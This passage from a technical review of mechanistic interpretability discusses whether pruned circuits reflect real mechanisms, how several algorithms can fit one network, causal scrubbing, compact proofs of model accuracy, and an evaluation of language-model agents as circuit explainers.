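*Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (2025) raises a more basic objection to circuits that come from a trained mask, warning that pruning "might simply learn a new solution" instead of uncovering the model's mechanism. It compares this to the strong lottery ticket hypothesis, which holds that a large enough network with random weights already contains a subnetwork that can do a given task. Choosing which of 32,500 connections to keep is a kind of training, even if the weights never change.

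The chain of three connections shows how this could happen. In the intact model, head 10.7 is a negative name mover, so it attends to "Mary" and lowers that name's score. The chain keeps only the head's values, so its queries and keys no longer depend on the text and it attends equally to every position. "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to" has 14 tokens, so "John" receives 2/14 of the attention and "Mary" 1/14. If the head still lowers the score of whatever it attends to, it now lowers "John" twice as much as "Mary", which leaves "Mary" with the higher score.

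If this explanation is right, the chain gets the answer by counting names, using a head that has nearly the opposite effect in the full model. The chain's accuracy would then show what GPT-2 small's weights can do when most of the network is missing, but not how the model normally finds the recipient. Mentioning Mary a second time would test the explanation, because it should remove the chain's preference.

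The training objective also affects how many solutions the search can find, and requiring a closer match to the model rules out many of them. Chen and colleagues repeated the indirect-object search with another mask-training method, Edge Pruning. When the mask only had to favour the right name, the least similar pair of circuits shared 6.4% of their connections. When it had to match the model's probabilities for every possible next token, the least similar pair shared 34%.

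The objection does not explain all the variation. ACDC trains no mask and removes connections according to their measured effects, yet its circuits changed when Chen and colleagues altered only the order in which it tested the heads within each layer. When removed connections carried values from another prompt, all the circuits shared 174 connections, about half of an average circuit, and the rest depended on the arbitrary testing order. When removed connections were set to zero, the circuits shared 302 connections, about 14% of an average circuit.

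Some evidence also suggests that trained masks can find the right circuit. *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning* (2024) reports that the method exactly recovered the known circuits of two networks compiled with Tracr. This rules out the strongest form of the objection, that training a mask always creates a new solution. But in compiled networks each variable has its own directions, so there are probably far fewer alternative circuits to find than in a trained language model.

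Testing every possible subset instead of training a mask also avoids the objection. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) does this for small groups of neurons in language models from three families. Alternative groups were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high. The choice of knockout mattered here too, since setting neurons to zero led to completely different conclusions about them than replacing their activations with values from other inputs.

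## One network, many candidate algorithms

A researcher who knows every component of a circuit may still be unable to tell which algorithm it carries out. Statisticians have a similar problem when they fit models to data. In the model y = (a + b)x, no amount of data can distinguish a = 1 and b = 4 from a = 2 and b = 3, because only the sum affects y. Statisticians call a parameter identifiable if enough data would determine its value. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) applies this idea to explanations of neural networks. An explanation is identifiable if it is the only one that meets the criteria interpretability researchers accept.

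### Starting from the circuit or from the algorithm

Méloux and colleagues distinguish two strategies. In "where-then-what", researchers find a circuit that reproduces the behaviour and then work out what its parts compute, as Wang and colleagues did for indirect object identification. In "what-then-where", they propose an algorithm and then search the network for activations that align with the algorithm's variables, as in distributed alignment search (DAS).

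To test whether either order leads to a single answer, the researchers trained MLPs on Boolean functions, whose inputs and outputs are all 0 or 1. The networks were small enough for a program to list every candidate explanation. One function was XOR (exclusive or), which outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1.

A small example shows how two explanations can fit one network. Suppose the inputs are a and b, and two neurons receive u = a − b and v = b − a. The network replaces negative values with zero and adds the results, which gives XOR. Two different diagrams of logic gates describe it:

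| | Gate at u | Gate at v | Output gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagram A | a AND NOT b | b AND NOT a | u OR v |
| Diagram B | a OR NOT b | b OR NOT a | NOT (u AND v) |

In diagram A, u and v count as 1 only when they equal 1, but in diagram B they also count as 1 when they equal 0.

| a, b | u, v | Output | Gates at u and v in diagram A | Gates at u and v in diagram B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |
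| 0, 1 | −1, 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, −1 | 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0, 0 | 1, 1 |

Every gate in both diagrams has the right value on all four inputs, so we can't choose between them by running the network normally, but we can with an interchange intervention. If we run the network on (0, 1) but set u to its value from (1, 0), both u and v are 1 and the network outputs 2. Diagram A predicts 1 here and diagram B predicts 0, so diagram A is the better description if any output above 0.5 counts as 1.

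Interventions can leave more than one candidate. In their XOR network, Méloux and colleagues found 85 circuits that reproduced the behaviour perfectly, with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, or about 45,500 circuit-interpretation pairs in total. When they started from the algorithm instead, they found 159 perfect mappings onto the network from just two candidates. The network aligned with several algorithms, and sometimes with the same algorithm in several different parts.

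These numbers are large partly because XOR is an easy test. There are only 16 Boolean functions on its four possible inputs, so a subnetwork that computed one of them at random would have a 1 in 16 chance of computing XOR. The number of explanations also grew with the size of the network. It fell when the network learned several tasks at once, perhaps because neurons that serve many tasks fit fewer descriptions. Language models are far larger than these networks and learn far more tasks, so which effect would be stronger in them is unclear. Méloux and colleagues also trained a network on a more realistic problem, the standard MNIST set of handwritten digits, and again found more than one valid circuit.

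### Aligning any algorithm with any network

DAS allows only linear alignment maps, but the definition of causal abstraction does not require them to be linear. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if the map can be any reversible function, every algorithm for a task aligns perfectly with every network that does the task. The proof rests on five assumptions:

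1. The possible inputs can be numbered one by one, as texts and digital images can.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
3. In every layer, each possible answer has some setting of the activations that leads to it.
4. The network is large enough to give every variable in the algorithm its own place, in the right order, with a neuron to spare in each layer.
5. The network does the task correctly on every input.

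The proof works because such a map can itself perform the algorithm's computation. Since different inputs produce different activations, the map can recover the input from the activations and compute any variable from it. An interchange intervention creates combinations of values that no ordinary input produces. The map can send each combination to activations that make the network produce the algorithm's output, and the third assumption guarantees that such activations exist.

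The two-neuron network that adds three numbers as (a + b) + c violates the second assumption, which is why a + (b + c) does not align with the network. Transformers probably lose less information. Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring rounding, a transformer with random starting weights almost surely satisfies the assumption.

The theorem proves that a map exists, but not that anyone can find it, so the researchers trained nonlinear maps on real networks. They used Pythia models and the indirect-object task, with an algorithm whose only variable is whether the giver is the first or the second person named. For models with random weights, which cannot do the task, the maps reached essentially 100% interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), compared with 50% for guessing between the two names. The maps could also align the algorithm with the two smallest trained models, which never learn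 the task. These results go beyond the theorem, which assumes that the network does the task. The ability to pick the right name must have come largely from the maps, each trained on a million interventions.

A further experiment used networks whose algorithm was known. The input contains three pairs of vectors, and p, q and r record whether the vectors in each pair match. The formulas (p AND q) OR (q AND r) and q AND (p OR r) always give the same answer but have different intermediate variables. Sutter and colleagues trained two networks, one to use each formula, and measured how well each formula aligned with each network's second layer. The figures are approximate and come from the best of ten runs.

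| The network's own formula | IIA of its own formula, linear map | IIA of the other formula, linear map | IIA of either formula, nonlinear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| (p AND q) OR (q AND r) | 100% | 75% | Nearly 100% |
| q AND (p OR r) | 100% | 65% | 100% |

The linear maps identified the right formula both times. The nonlinear maps fitted the wrong formula about as well as the right one, so their high scores are almost no evidence of which formula the network uses.

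### The same argument about rocks and walls

Philosophers made a similar argument about physical systems decades earlier. In 1967, Hilary Putnam proposed that a system implements a computation if its states correspond to the states of the computation and follow one another in the right order. Putnam argued in 1988 that this condition is far too weak, as did John Searle in 1992. A rock warming in the sun passes through a series of slightly different states. If we label them "red", "green" and "amber" in turn, the rock counts as running the program of a traffic light. Searle's example was a wall that counts as running a word processor because some pattern in the movement of its molecules has the same structure as the program.

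David Chalmers replied in 1996 that a system must also have the right parts and be built so that it would behave correctly in situations that never arise. A traffic light would have changed earlier if a pedestrian had pressed its button, but nothing about the rock corresponds to pressing the button. Chalmers therefore describes a computation's state as a list of components. Each component must correspond to its own part of the system, and the parts must affect one another as the components do.

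In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) observe that Sutter and colleagues' theorem is a stronger version of Putnam's and Searle's argument. The alignments it constructs give every variable its own place and the right effects under intervention, which is much of what Chalmers asked for. The theorem is weaker in one respect, because it applies only to networks that already do the task, not to rocks.

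Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that a network implements a great many algorithms, but deny that every one of them explains it. An explanation should also help predict what the network will do on untested inputs and after further training, and most of the contrived alignments would be useless for that.

### One set of heads in two algorithms

The same components can take part in several algorithms, even without contrived alignment maps. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compares two tasks in GPT-2 Medium, a larger version of GPT-2 small. The first is indirect object identification. In the second, the prompt lists three coloured objects, such as "a blue pencil, a black necklace, and a yellow lighter", and asks for the colour of one.

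Both circuits begin with heads that detect a repeated word and end with heads that copy a word to the output. In the indirect-object task, the repeated name is the one to avoid, but in the colour task the repeated object ("pencil") shows which colour to copy. Of the 32 heads across the two circuits, 25 (78%) are in both. The indirect-object circuit also has three inhibition heads and a negative mover head. The colour circuit instead has three "content gatherer" heads, which bring information about the question to the last position. A researcher could not tell from the shared heads alone whether the model was looking for the repeated item or avoiding it.

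Li and Subramani later found large overlaps between circuits for unrelated tasks when the units were heads and MLP blocks, so an overlap of 78% is weaker evidence than it may seem. Merullo and colleagues got better evidence from an intervention. GPT-2 Medium answered only 49.6% of the colour questions correctly, and its inhibition heads were active but spread their signal over all the colours. When the researchers made four heads behave as they do in the indirect-object task, accuracy rose to 93.7%, and later heads changed as expected from the indirect-object circuit. This shows how the copying heads respond to a useful signal, but the model does not normally produce that signal on the colour task.

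Later studies have not established how common such reuse is. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) reviews several of them and concludes that researchers should assume neither reuse nor its absence in a new setting. In its experiments, heads selected on a symbolic task also affected answers to a version in ordinary language. Both versions require a "yes" or "no" answer, so the heads may be reused only for the final step of producing that answer.

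### Restricting the alignment map

If unrestricted maps make alignment trivial, an obvious remedy is to allow only simple maps. In the experiment with p, q and r, linear maps picked out the right formula in both networks, which supports this remedy. In Pythia-410M, the linear map's accuracy also rose during training roughly as the model learned the indirect-object task, while the most complex map was nearly perfect from the start.

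Restricting the maps to linear ones assumes that networks encode variables linearly, but Sutter and colleagues cite evidence that networks encode some variables nonlinearly, and a linear map would miss these. Using a more complex map could reveal them, but might also lead researchers to infer variables that the network doesn't have. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who used probes argued for years about how complex a probe should be, without settling the question.

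A linear map can also produce a variable that the network doesn't use. For example, the network that adds three numbers with x = a + b and y = c could have a third neuron, z = a, that feeds into nothing. The output would still be x + y, but b + c could now be calculated as x + y − z. For the target input (1, 2, 3), the activations are x = 3, y = 3 and z = 1. For the source input (4, 5, 7), b + c is 12, so if the network used the algorithm a + (b + c), copying this value into the target would give 1 + 12 = 13.

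To make the copy, a linear map keeps y and z fixed and changes x until x + y − z equals 12. This makes x equal to 10 and the output 13, as predicted. The same calculation works for every pair of inputs, so the network passes every interchange intervention for a + (b + c) as well as for (a + b) + c, even though no part of it adds b to c.

DAS is somewhat stricter, because it changes activations only along the direction from which it reads the variable. In this network it would raise the output from 6 to 10.7 instead of 13. But if the unused neuron held 10a rather than a, the output would reach 12.97. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) makes the general point that exact agreement between a network and an algorithm under intervention does not show where the network represents each variable.

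*Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) reports a related problem in pretrained language models. A parasite feature combines two directions that are unrelated in the model's normal operation. One separates the inputs by some property, and the other changes the output. For example, a model may have one direction that distinguishes "man" from "woman" and another that determines whether the next verb is "is" or "are". An alignment map that combines the two makes it look as if the subject's gender determines whether the verb is plural.

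They found parasite features in tasks on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition, using linear maps only slightly more flexible than rotations. Makelov and colleagues' earlier examples relied on a normally dormant pathway, whereas here the model uses the direction that changes the output. A weakness of the account is that it doesn't fully define when two directions are unrelated, though the paper offers conditions that should usually be sufficient.

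### Preferring the simplest account

When several algorithms fit equally well, the shortest can be the wrong choice, as the formulas with p, q and r show. q AND (p OR r) has two gates and (p AND q) OR (q AND r) has three, so a preference for short formulas would pick the first for both networks, even though one of them was trained to use the second.

A better rule might also count the complexity of the alignment map. In that experiment, the wrong formula needed a nonlinear map to match the accuracy that the right one reached with a linear map. But researchers would then have to decide how much extra accuracy justifies a more complex map, and *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* offers no principled way to decide. The length of an algorithm also depends on the notation, as with the networks whose multiplication became simple once each number was replaced by its discrete logarithm.

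Geiger, Harding and Icard give a better reason to prefer short algorithms, which is that training often seems to produce them. They cite evidence that learning in networks favours compact descriptions, and that general methods gradually replace memorised answers during training. This makes a short algorithm a sensible first guess, but it is not evidence that a particular network uses that algorithm.

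### Testing on new inputs

An alignment map that has memorised its training data should fail on unfamiliar inputs. In the main experiments on Pythia, the training and test data shared names but no sentences. When Sutter, Minder and colleagues used different names for the test, even complex maps no longer worked on Pythia-410M with random weights, although their false alignment had scored as perfect on the usual test. On the trained model, the nonlinear map was still perfect and the linear map was fairly accurate.

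New inputs are less useful for choosing between algorithms in a trained network. The test vectors in the p, q and r experiment were new, yet the nonlinear maps still fitted the wrong formula. The false alignment with a + (b + c) works for any three numbers, because the unused neuron always holds a. New inputs are informative only if the rival accounts make different predictions for them.

Geiger, Harding and Icard describe such a test for a child who can tell whether two pairs of pictures show the same relation (both matching or both different). If the child learned a general method from shapes and faces, it should also work for arrows pointing up or down. A failure would suggest that the child's concept of "same" covers only some kinds of picture. For language models, they cite experiments in which locating a variable with linear maps helped predict whether a model would answer a question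 correctly when an irrelevant detail was changed, such as giving a price in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars.

### Combining several kinds of evidence

An alignment that passes one kind of test may fail another. Knocking out the neuron z in the adding network never changes the output, so the network can't be using z. But b + c can't be recovered without z, which rules out a + (b + c) as an account of how the network adds. Méloux and colleagues point to Vilas and colleagues' framework, which requires researchers to validate an explanation with several complementary criteria.

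However, the tests must be able to fail independently. A linear probe would read b + c perfectly from the three neurons and would seem to confirm the linear alignment, but only because both methods make the same mistake of treating the unused neuron as part of the computation. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) suggests asking whether sparse autoencoders, probes and DAS converge on equivalent representations, and argues that this is easier to answer than whether any of them has found the true variables. But such agreement would be reassuring mainly between methods that make different assumptions.

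*Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied the choices a careful researcher could defend when searching for a circuit, and found that the resulting circuits were not functionally interchangeable. By contrast, Makou and colleagues found that copying circuits with different connections worked almost equally well on one another's prompts. Researchers therefore have to test in each case whether alternative explanations are equivalent.

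### Accepting more than one explanation

Méloux and colleagues also consider dropping the demand for a single explanation. On this pragmatic view, several explanations of one network are acceptable if each predicts the network's behaviour or lets people control it.

This works well when the aim is control. Geiger, Harding and Icard note that even with a contrived alignment, a researcher can work out how to change the activations so that the network produces the algorithm's answer. Someone who only wanted to steer the adding network could use a + (b + c) without error.

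The same account would mislead someone who wanted to repair the network or make it smaller. It implies that the network needs a separate record of a, but deleting z would leave its addition intact. Diagrams A and B for XOR likewise make the same predictions for every ordinary input but different ones once someone copies u from one input to another. Before accepting two explanations as equally good, a researcher therefore has to state which inputs and interventions they need to cover. If they also need to cover further training, tests on the current network may not be enough, because two explanations that match now could make different predictions about what the network will learn next.

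## What a complete mechanistic explanation must contain

A complete explanation can't simply be the most detailed one. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* calls a full record of a network's arithmetic the "straightforward explanation". This record includes every step but explains little. GPT-2 small performs more than a billion multiplications on one sentence about John and Mary, and a list of them would not show what the model would do with another sentence.

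The philosophers of neuroscience Carl Craver and David Kaplan argued in 2020 that a complete explanation contains all the details relevant to a phenomenon and no others. Which details are relevant depends on what the phenomenon is contrasted with. For example, an explanation of why GPT-2 small predicts "Mary" instead of "them" must include what makes it predict a name, but an explanation of why it predicts "Mary" instead of "John" should leave that out. In 2011, Kaplan and Craver also required the variables in an explanatory model to correspond to parts or activities of the real mechanism, and the dependencies between variables to correspond to causal relations between those parts. A formula that only predicts outputs does not meet this requirement, even if its predictions are accurate.

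Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, express the balance between detail and brevity as a sum:

total length = length of the explanation + length of the corrections needed to recover what the network computes.

The full record needs no corrections but is enormous. The description "the network computes a mathematical function" is short, but its corrections would have to contain nearly everything about the network. Gauderis and colleagues would set a limit on the error allowed in each part and choose the shortest explanation that stays within it.

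Length is hard to define because it depends on which concepts the reader already has. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, distinguish three measures: the number of entities an explanation mentions, the number of bits needed to write it down, and the length of the shortest program that generates it. These can rank explanations differently. For example, researchers who judged sparse autoencoders by bits instead of by the number of active features avoided unwanted splitting of features into narrower ones.

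### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Wang and colleagues judged their indirect-object circuit by three criteria. Let M be the whole model and C the circuit. F(X) is the average logit difference when the components in X keep their real activations and the rest take average values. C∖K is C without the components in K.

| Criterion | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Faithfulness | \|F(M) − F(C)\| is small |
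| Completeness | \|F(M∖K) − F(C∖K)\| is small for every subset K of C |
| Minimality | For every component v in C, there is a subset K of the other components for which \|F(C∖K) − F(C∖(K ∪ {v}))\| is large |

The tests have to remove subsets of components because some components act as backups for others. Suppose head p raises the logit difference by 3, and head q does the same only when p is missing. A circuit that contains only p is faithful, since the circuit and the model both score 3. But it is incomplete, because when p is removed, the circuit scores 0 and the model still scores 3. Adding q fixes this. Head q also passes the test for minimality, because removing it after p lowers the larger circuit's score from 3 to 0, even though removing q alone has no effect.

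The 26 heads reproduced 87% of the model's logit difference. Completeness is harder to establish because 26 heads have more than 67 million subsets. Wang and colleagues searched for the subsets where the circuit and the model differed most, found large differences, and concluded that their account still had gaps. Ayonrinde and Jaburi add that the three criteria conflict, so a circuit cannot always satisfy all of them.

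All three criteria compare only the final outputs. A circuit could therefore pass them while researchers misdescribe what its components compute.

### Checking the steps as well as the output

*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* distinguishes behavioural from explanatory faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it matches the network's outputs, and explanatorily faithful if its intermediate values also match the network's activations at each layer. The paper argues that an explanation which predicts the activations at every layer, and remains accurate under interventions on them, is probably close to the truth, because its success would otherwise be a remarkable coincidence. This argument is weaker when several explanations pass the same tests, as they did for the XOR networks.

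Causal scrubbing, proposed in 2022 by Lawrence Chan and colleagues at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, tests the intermediate steps by intervention. The researcher first hypothesises which properties of the input each activation depends on. The method then replaces each activation with its value from another input that shares those properties, and replaces activations hypothesised to be irrelevant with values from random inputs. If the hypothesis is right, the network should perform as well as before.

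The network that adds three numbers uses the neurons x = a + b and y = c. If x matters only through the sum a + b, its value on (1, 2, 3) can be replaced with its value on (2, 1, 8). Both values are 3, so the output stays at 6. If x instead mattered only through whether a + b is odd, its value on (4, 5, 7), which is 9, would also be a valid replacement. But that replacement changes the output to 12, which refutes this second hypothesis.

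A full record of the network's arithmetic easily passes causal scrubbing. If every difference between inputs counts as relevant, an activation can only be replaced with its own value, so the network's output stays the same. Causal scrubbing can therefore detect missing details but not unnecessary ones.

*Mechanistically Interpreting a Transformer-based 2-SAT Solver* (Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues, 2024) sets out four conditions for an explanation made up of successive steps. Each condition must hold on all but a small fraction of inputs.

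| What the explanation has to predict | Do the intermediate values match? | Does the output survive if the explanation replaces this part of the network? |
|---|---|---|
| One step, given the network's own activations before it | Component equivalence | Component replaceability |
| All the steps up to that point, given only the input | Prefix equivalence | Prefix replaceability |

The second row matters because errors can accumulate. Suppose an explanation has three steps, and each is wrong on a different 4% of inputs. Every step would pass a 5% limit on its own, but the whole explanation would fail on 12% of inputs. Palumbo and colleagues observe that Nanda, Chan and colleagues tested the steps of their original analysis of modular addition one at a time, not in sequence.

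They applied the conditions to a two-layer transformer trained on 2-SAT, the task of deciding whether any assignment of true and false satisfies a logical formula such as "(x₀ or x₁) and (x₁ or not x₂)". Setting x₀ to true and the other two variables to false satisfies this formula. The network correctly classified 99.76% of new formulas with ten clauses and up to five variables.

According to Palumbo and colleagues, the first layer collects the two terms of each clause in one place, and the second checks the formula against different assignments. Five variables have only 32 possible assignments, so a small network can run these checks. The researchers could interpret the first layer from its attention patterns alone, but they had to fit decision trees to the activations to interpret the second. They present evidence that their account meets all four conditions, which they consider necessary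 but perhaps not sufficient. They leave it to human judgement whether an explanation is understandable.

### Turning an explanation into a proof

A compact proof tests an explanation's accuracy and brevity together. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) uses an explanation of a network to prove a minimum accuracy for it. Trying every input also proves this, but is slow and requires no understanding. A good explanation should give a shorter proof without lowering the guaranteed accuracy much.

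"Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability" studies 151 one-layer transformers trained to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. The networks were right on 99.92% of the 16,777,216 possible inputs. Each network has one attention head, which attends more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Raising a number by one multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4.

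For the input 10, 9, 9, 9, the 10 therefore gets about 53% of the attention and the three nines share 47%. When the head copies a number, that number's score exceeds the others by about 22 on average, so the score for 10 should exceed the score for 9 by about 22 × (0.53 − 0.47), or roughly 1.5 with less rounding. The last number also affects the output through a direct path that bypasses the head and typically changes scores by about 2.5. This path has almost no effect on the network's accuracy, but a proof that ignores its pattern has to assume that it favours 9, so it cannot guarantee the right answer here.

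Gross and colleagues compared 102 proof strategies. The table shows four of them, with the number of arithmetic operations each requires.

| Proof strategy | Operations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 2⁴⁷ | 99.9% |
| Check attention, copying and the direct path separately | 2²⁵ | 95.3% |
| Also use the explanation of how attention and copying work | 2²¹ | 70.2% |
| The same, with a cruder limit on the errors | 2²¹ | 34.9% |

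Dividing the network into its three paths makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points. Using more of the explanation shortens the proof further but weakens the guarantee, because the real network does not follow the explanation exactly.

Gross and colleagues identify these small deviations as the main obstacle. A proof has to assume that deviations with no known structure combine in the worst possible way. With many components, the assumed error can exceed the difference in score between the right answer and the next best, even if the real error is small. In 2025, Ayonrinde and Jaburi wrote that nobody knew how to get useful guarantees of this kind for much larger models.

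### Two accounts of one network

A dispute about small networks shows what compact proofs add to other tests. The networks learn to combine permutations, which here are the 120 ways to rearrange five objects. Each network receives two permutations and must output the single permutation that has the same effect as doing one after the other. Mathematicians call such a set of operations a group and combining them group multiplication.

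*A Toy Model of Universality* (Chughtai, Chan and Nanda, 2023) argued that the networks multiply matrices. With three objects instead of five, the six permutations correspond to the six ways of rotating or flipping an equilateral triangle onto itself. Each permutation has a 2 × 2 matrix. To combine two permutations, the network multiplies their matrices. It then multiplies the result by the inverse of each candidate answer's matrix and adds up the diagonal entries. The total is 2 for the right answer, 0 for the three candidates that differ from it by a flip, and −1 for the two that differ by a rotation.

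In a network trained on five objects, they found two such sets of matrices. The scores predicted by these matrices explained 84.8% of the variance in the network's own scores. Using only the explained part of the network's scores lowered its loss on new examples by 70%.

*Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (Stander, Yu and colleagues, 2023) repeated the setup and reached a different conclusion. In this account, neurons track where individual objects go. To check whether object 1 ends up in place 5, the network encodes the place to which the first permutation moves object 1, using the numbers 4, 2, 0, −2 and −4 for places 1 to 5. It also encodes the place from which the second permutation moves an object to place 5, using the same numbers with the opposite sign. If the two places match, the numbers cancel. Otherwise, one of two neurons fires and raises the scores of permutations that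 do not move object 1 to place 5. With 25 combinations of object and place, the network can identify every permutation.

Both teams had experimental evidence for their accounts. Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, found that both had described individual neurons correctly but had not explained how they work together. Chughtai and colleagues did not explain how neurons that only replace negative values with zero can multiply matrices. Stander and colleagues' account fits many possible sets of weights, including some that would make the network perform badly.

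The revised account combines the two. In the triangle example, the matrices only ever move the corners onto one another. Let b and b′ be the vectors from the centre to any two corners, which may be the same, let a be a fixed vector, and let R(x) be the matrix for permutation x. For inputs x and y, the neuron for b and b′ computes

n = max(0, b·R(x)a − a·R(y)b′)

and adds −n × (b·R(z)b′) to the score of each candidate answer z. There are nine pairs of corners and so nine neurons. If the products of a with the three corners are 1, 0 and −1, the right answer scores 2 and the other five candidates score 0.5, 0.5, −1, −1 and −1.

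These six scores are the same for all 36 pairs of inputs, because each score depends only on how the candidate differs from the right answer. Checking one pair is therefore enough, which is why the explanation shortens the proof. The proof then sets an upper limit on how far the real network's scores can be from these ideal scores. If the combined error is always less than 1.5, the right answer must get the highest score.

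Wu and colleagues applied this method to 100 networks trained on permutations of five objects.

| Basis of the proof | Average guaranteed accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Trying every pair | 100% | 2.20 seconds |
| Stander and colleagues' account | 0% | – |
| Wu and colleagues' account | 50.4% | 0.75 seconds |

The guarantee averaged 50.4%, but it was close to 100% for about half of the networks and 0% for most of the rest. Among the failures, the researchers found many networks that did not follow their account and that they did not yet understand. In these networks, either the vector a varied between neurons, or the neurons for some pairs of corners were missing. Among the 55 networks without these problems, the average guarantee was 91.7%.

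However, a failed proof is not strong evidence against an explanation. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their proof for Stander and colleagues' account may have been more pessimistic than necessary. Interventions, on the other hand, can seem to support a wrong explanation. When Wu and colleagues repeated Stander and colleagues' interventions on a network that could not work as the account described, the results still pointed in the same direction, so the original results were weak support for the account.

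The revised account also explained why networks learn one set of 4 × 4 matrices much more often than another set of the same size, although it was not designed to. On this account, the common set needs at least 25 neurons and the rare one at least 100. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (2026) studies whether training leads networks to such matrices for any finite group.

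### What each level has to supply

A complete explanation needs a claim at each of the four levels and evidence for the links between them. It must also state how the steps depend on one another and which parts of the account hold for other networks. The last column of the table gives the closest principle from Hu and colleagues, who drew their principles from the history of neuroscience.

| Part of the explanation | What it has to state | Evidence | Hu and colleagues' principle |
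|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | The function, the inputs, the metric and the reference inputs | Agreement with the model across all the inputs, including its errors | What researchers find depends on how they measure it |
| Task variables | Which activations stand for which values | New values produce the outputs that the algorithm predicts | A network may represent information without using it |
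| Operations | How the network computes each variable from others | Interventions for which rival operations predict different results | Showing that a component matters does not show what it does |
| Components | Which parts carry out each step, and what the remaining parts do | Comparisons of circuit and model with parts removed | The choice of unit is a hypothesis |
| Organisation | Which steps depend on which | Interventions on several components together | Knowing each role does not show how the roles depend on one another |
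| Other networks | What stays the same when the components change | Tests on other training runs, sizes and designs | Look for what is stable, then reconsider the choice of unit |

Hu and colleagues do not expect one study to cover every row, and they set no fixed order, which suits the way research usually proceeds. For example, if a circuit's heads change during training while its steps stay the same, researchers may have to go back and describe the mechanism in terms other than heads. However, the principles don't limit the length of an explanation, so they also need a measure of brevity.

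Ayonrinde and Jaburi find circuit research weakest on the last row. Most studies explain one behaviour at a time, without showing how its circuit relates to others or which circuits to expect in a new network. Induction heads are a partial exception, since models seem to use them in many tasks. Ayonrinde and Jaburi worry similarly about cataloguing every feature in a model, which they compare with describing every species of beetle without learning how the species evolved.

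Marr would add a reason why the function suits the task. We need this reason to fully explain why training produced that behaviour, but not to fully explain how the network produces its answers.

### Two explanations compared

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Leo Gao and colleagues at OpenAI tried to train networks that are easier to explain. They trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero, so that each neuron had few connections. For a given task, they then removed the parts of the network that the task did not need by replacing those parts' activations with averages.

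One task was to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the resulting circuit, one neuron in the first layer detects quotation marks of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where that second signal determines the prediction.

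| | Indirect objects in GPT-2 small | Quotation marks in a weight-sparse transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour | Precise, but the circuit misses most of the model's errors and some new prompts | Precise, for a simpler choice between two tokens |
| Task variables | The order of the names around "and", and the repeated name, with much variation left over | Whether a token is a quotation mark, and which kind |
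| Operations | Strong evidence for the name movers, weaker for the duplicate-token heads | Mostly readable from a few weights |
| Components | 26 heads, with the role of the MLP blocks unexplained | A few neurons and one attention head |
| Other networks | Partly the same in Pythia models | Little evidence that ordinary transformers work this way |

The quotation-mark circuit is closer to complete in every row except the last. Another circuit from the same study also led to a successful prediction. To work out how deeply nested a list is, the model averages a signal from the opening brackets over the text. A longer text dilutes the average, so the researchers predicted that long inputs would mislead the model, and this happened.

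The study has two main limits. First, the researchers found the circuits by training a mask, so, as with other pruned circuits, the search may have created a new mechanism rather than uncovered the existing one. Second, the networks it explains were designed to be interpretable. Gao and colleagues reported that these sparse models were less capable than ordinary ones of the same size, and that keeping them interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights remained difficult. Their attempts to use sparse models to explain existing dense ones were preliminary.

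### Explanations written by AI agents

Researchers take a long time to explain even a small circuit, and several groups have tried giving the work to AI agents. Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, tested this on 84 small transformers built from RASP programs, so the role of each component was known. The agent received the circuit and some examples of inputs and outputs. For each component, it had to observe the activations, propose a role, and test the proposal by intervening. Khan and colleagues also tried three of the language models they used as agents on a circuit for adding three numbers in Llama-3-8B. The agents' models date from 2025 and early 2026, and stronger ones have since appeared.

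| | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4 | Qwen-3-Coder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks described correctly | 83% | 75% | 63% | 25% |
| Average score for component descriptions (out of 1) | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.25 |
| Code that ran without errors | 80% | 93% | 52% | 62% |
| Components of the Llama circuit described correctly | 1 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 | – |

Describing the task was easier than describing the components. The stronger models usually proposed roles that fitted their observations. Most failures came later, in designing the test or running the code. GPT-5.4 designed the best tests but often could not run them. Gemini did best on the small transformers and worst on Llama, where it often mistook signals that merely accompany the answer for causes of it.

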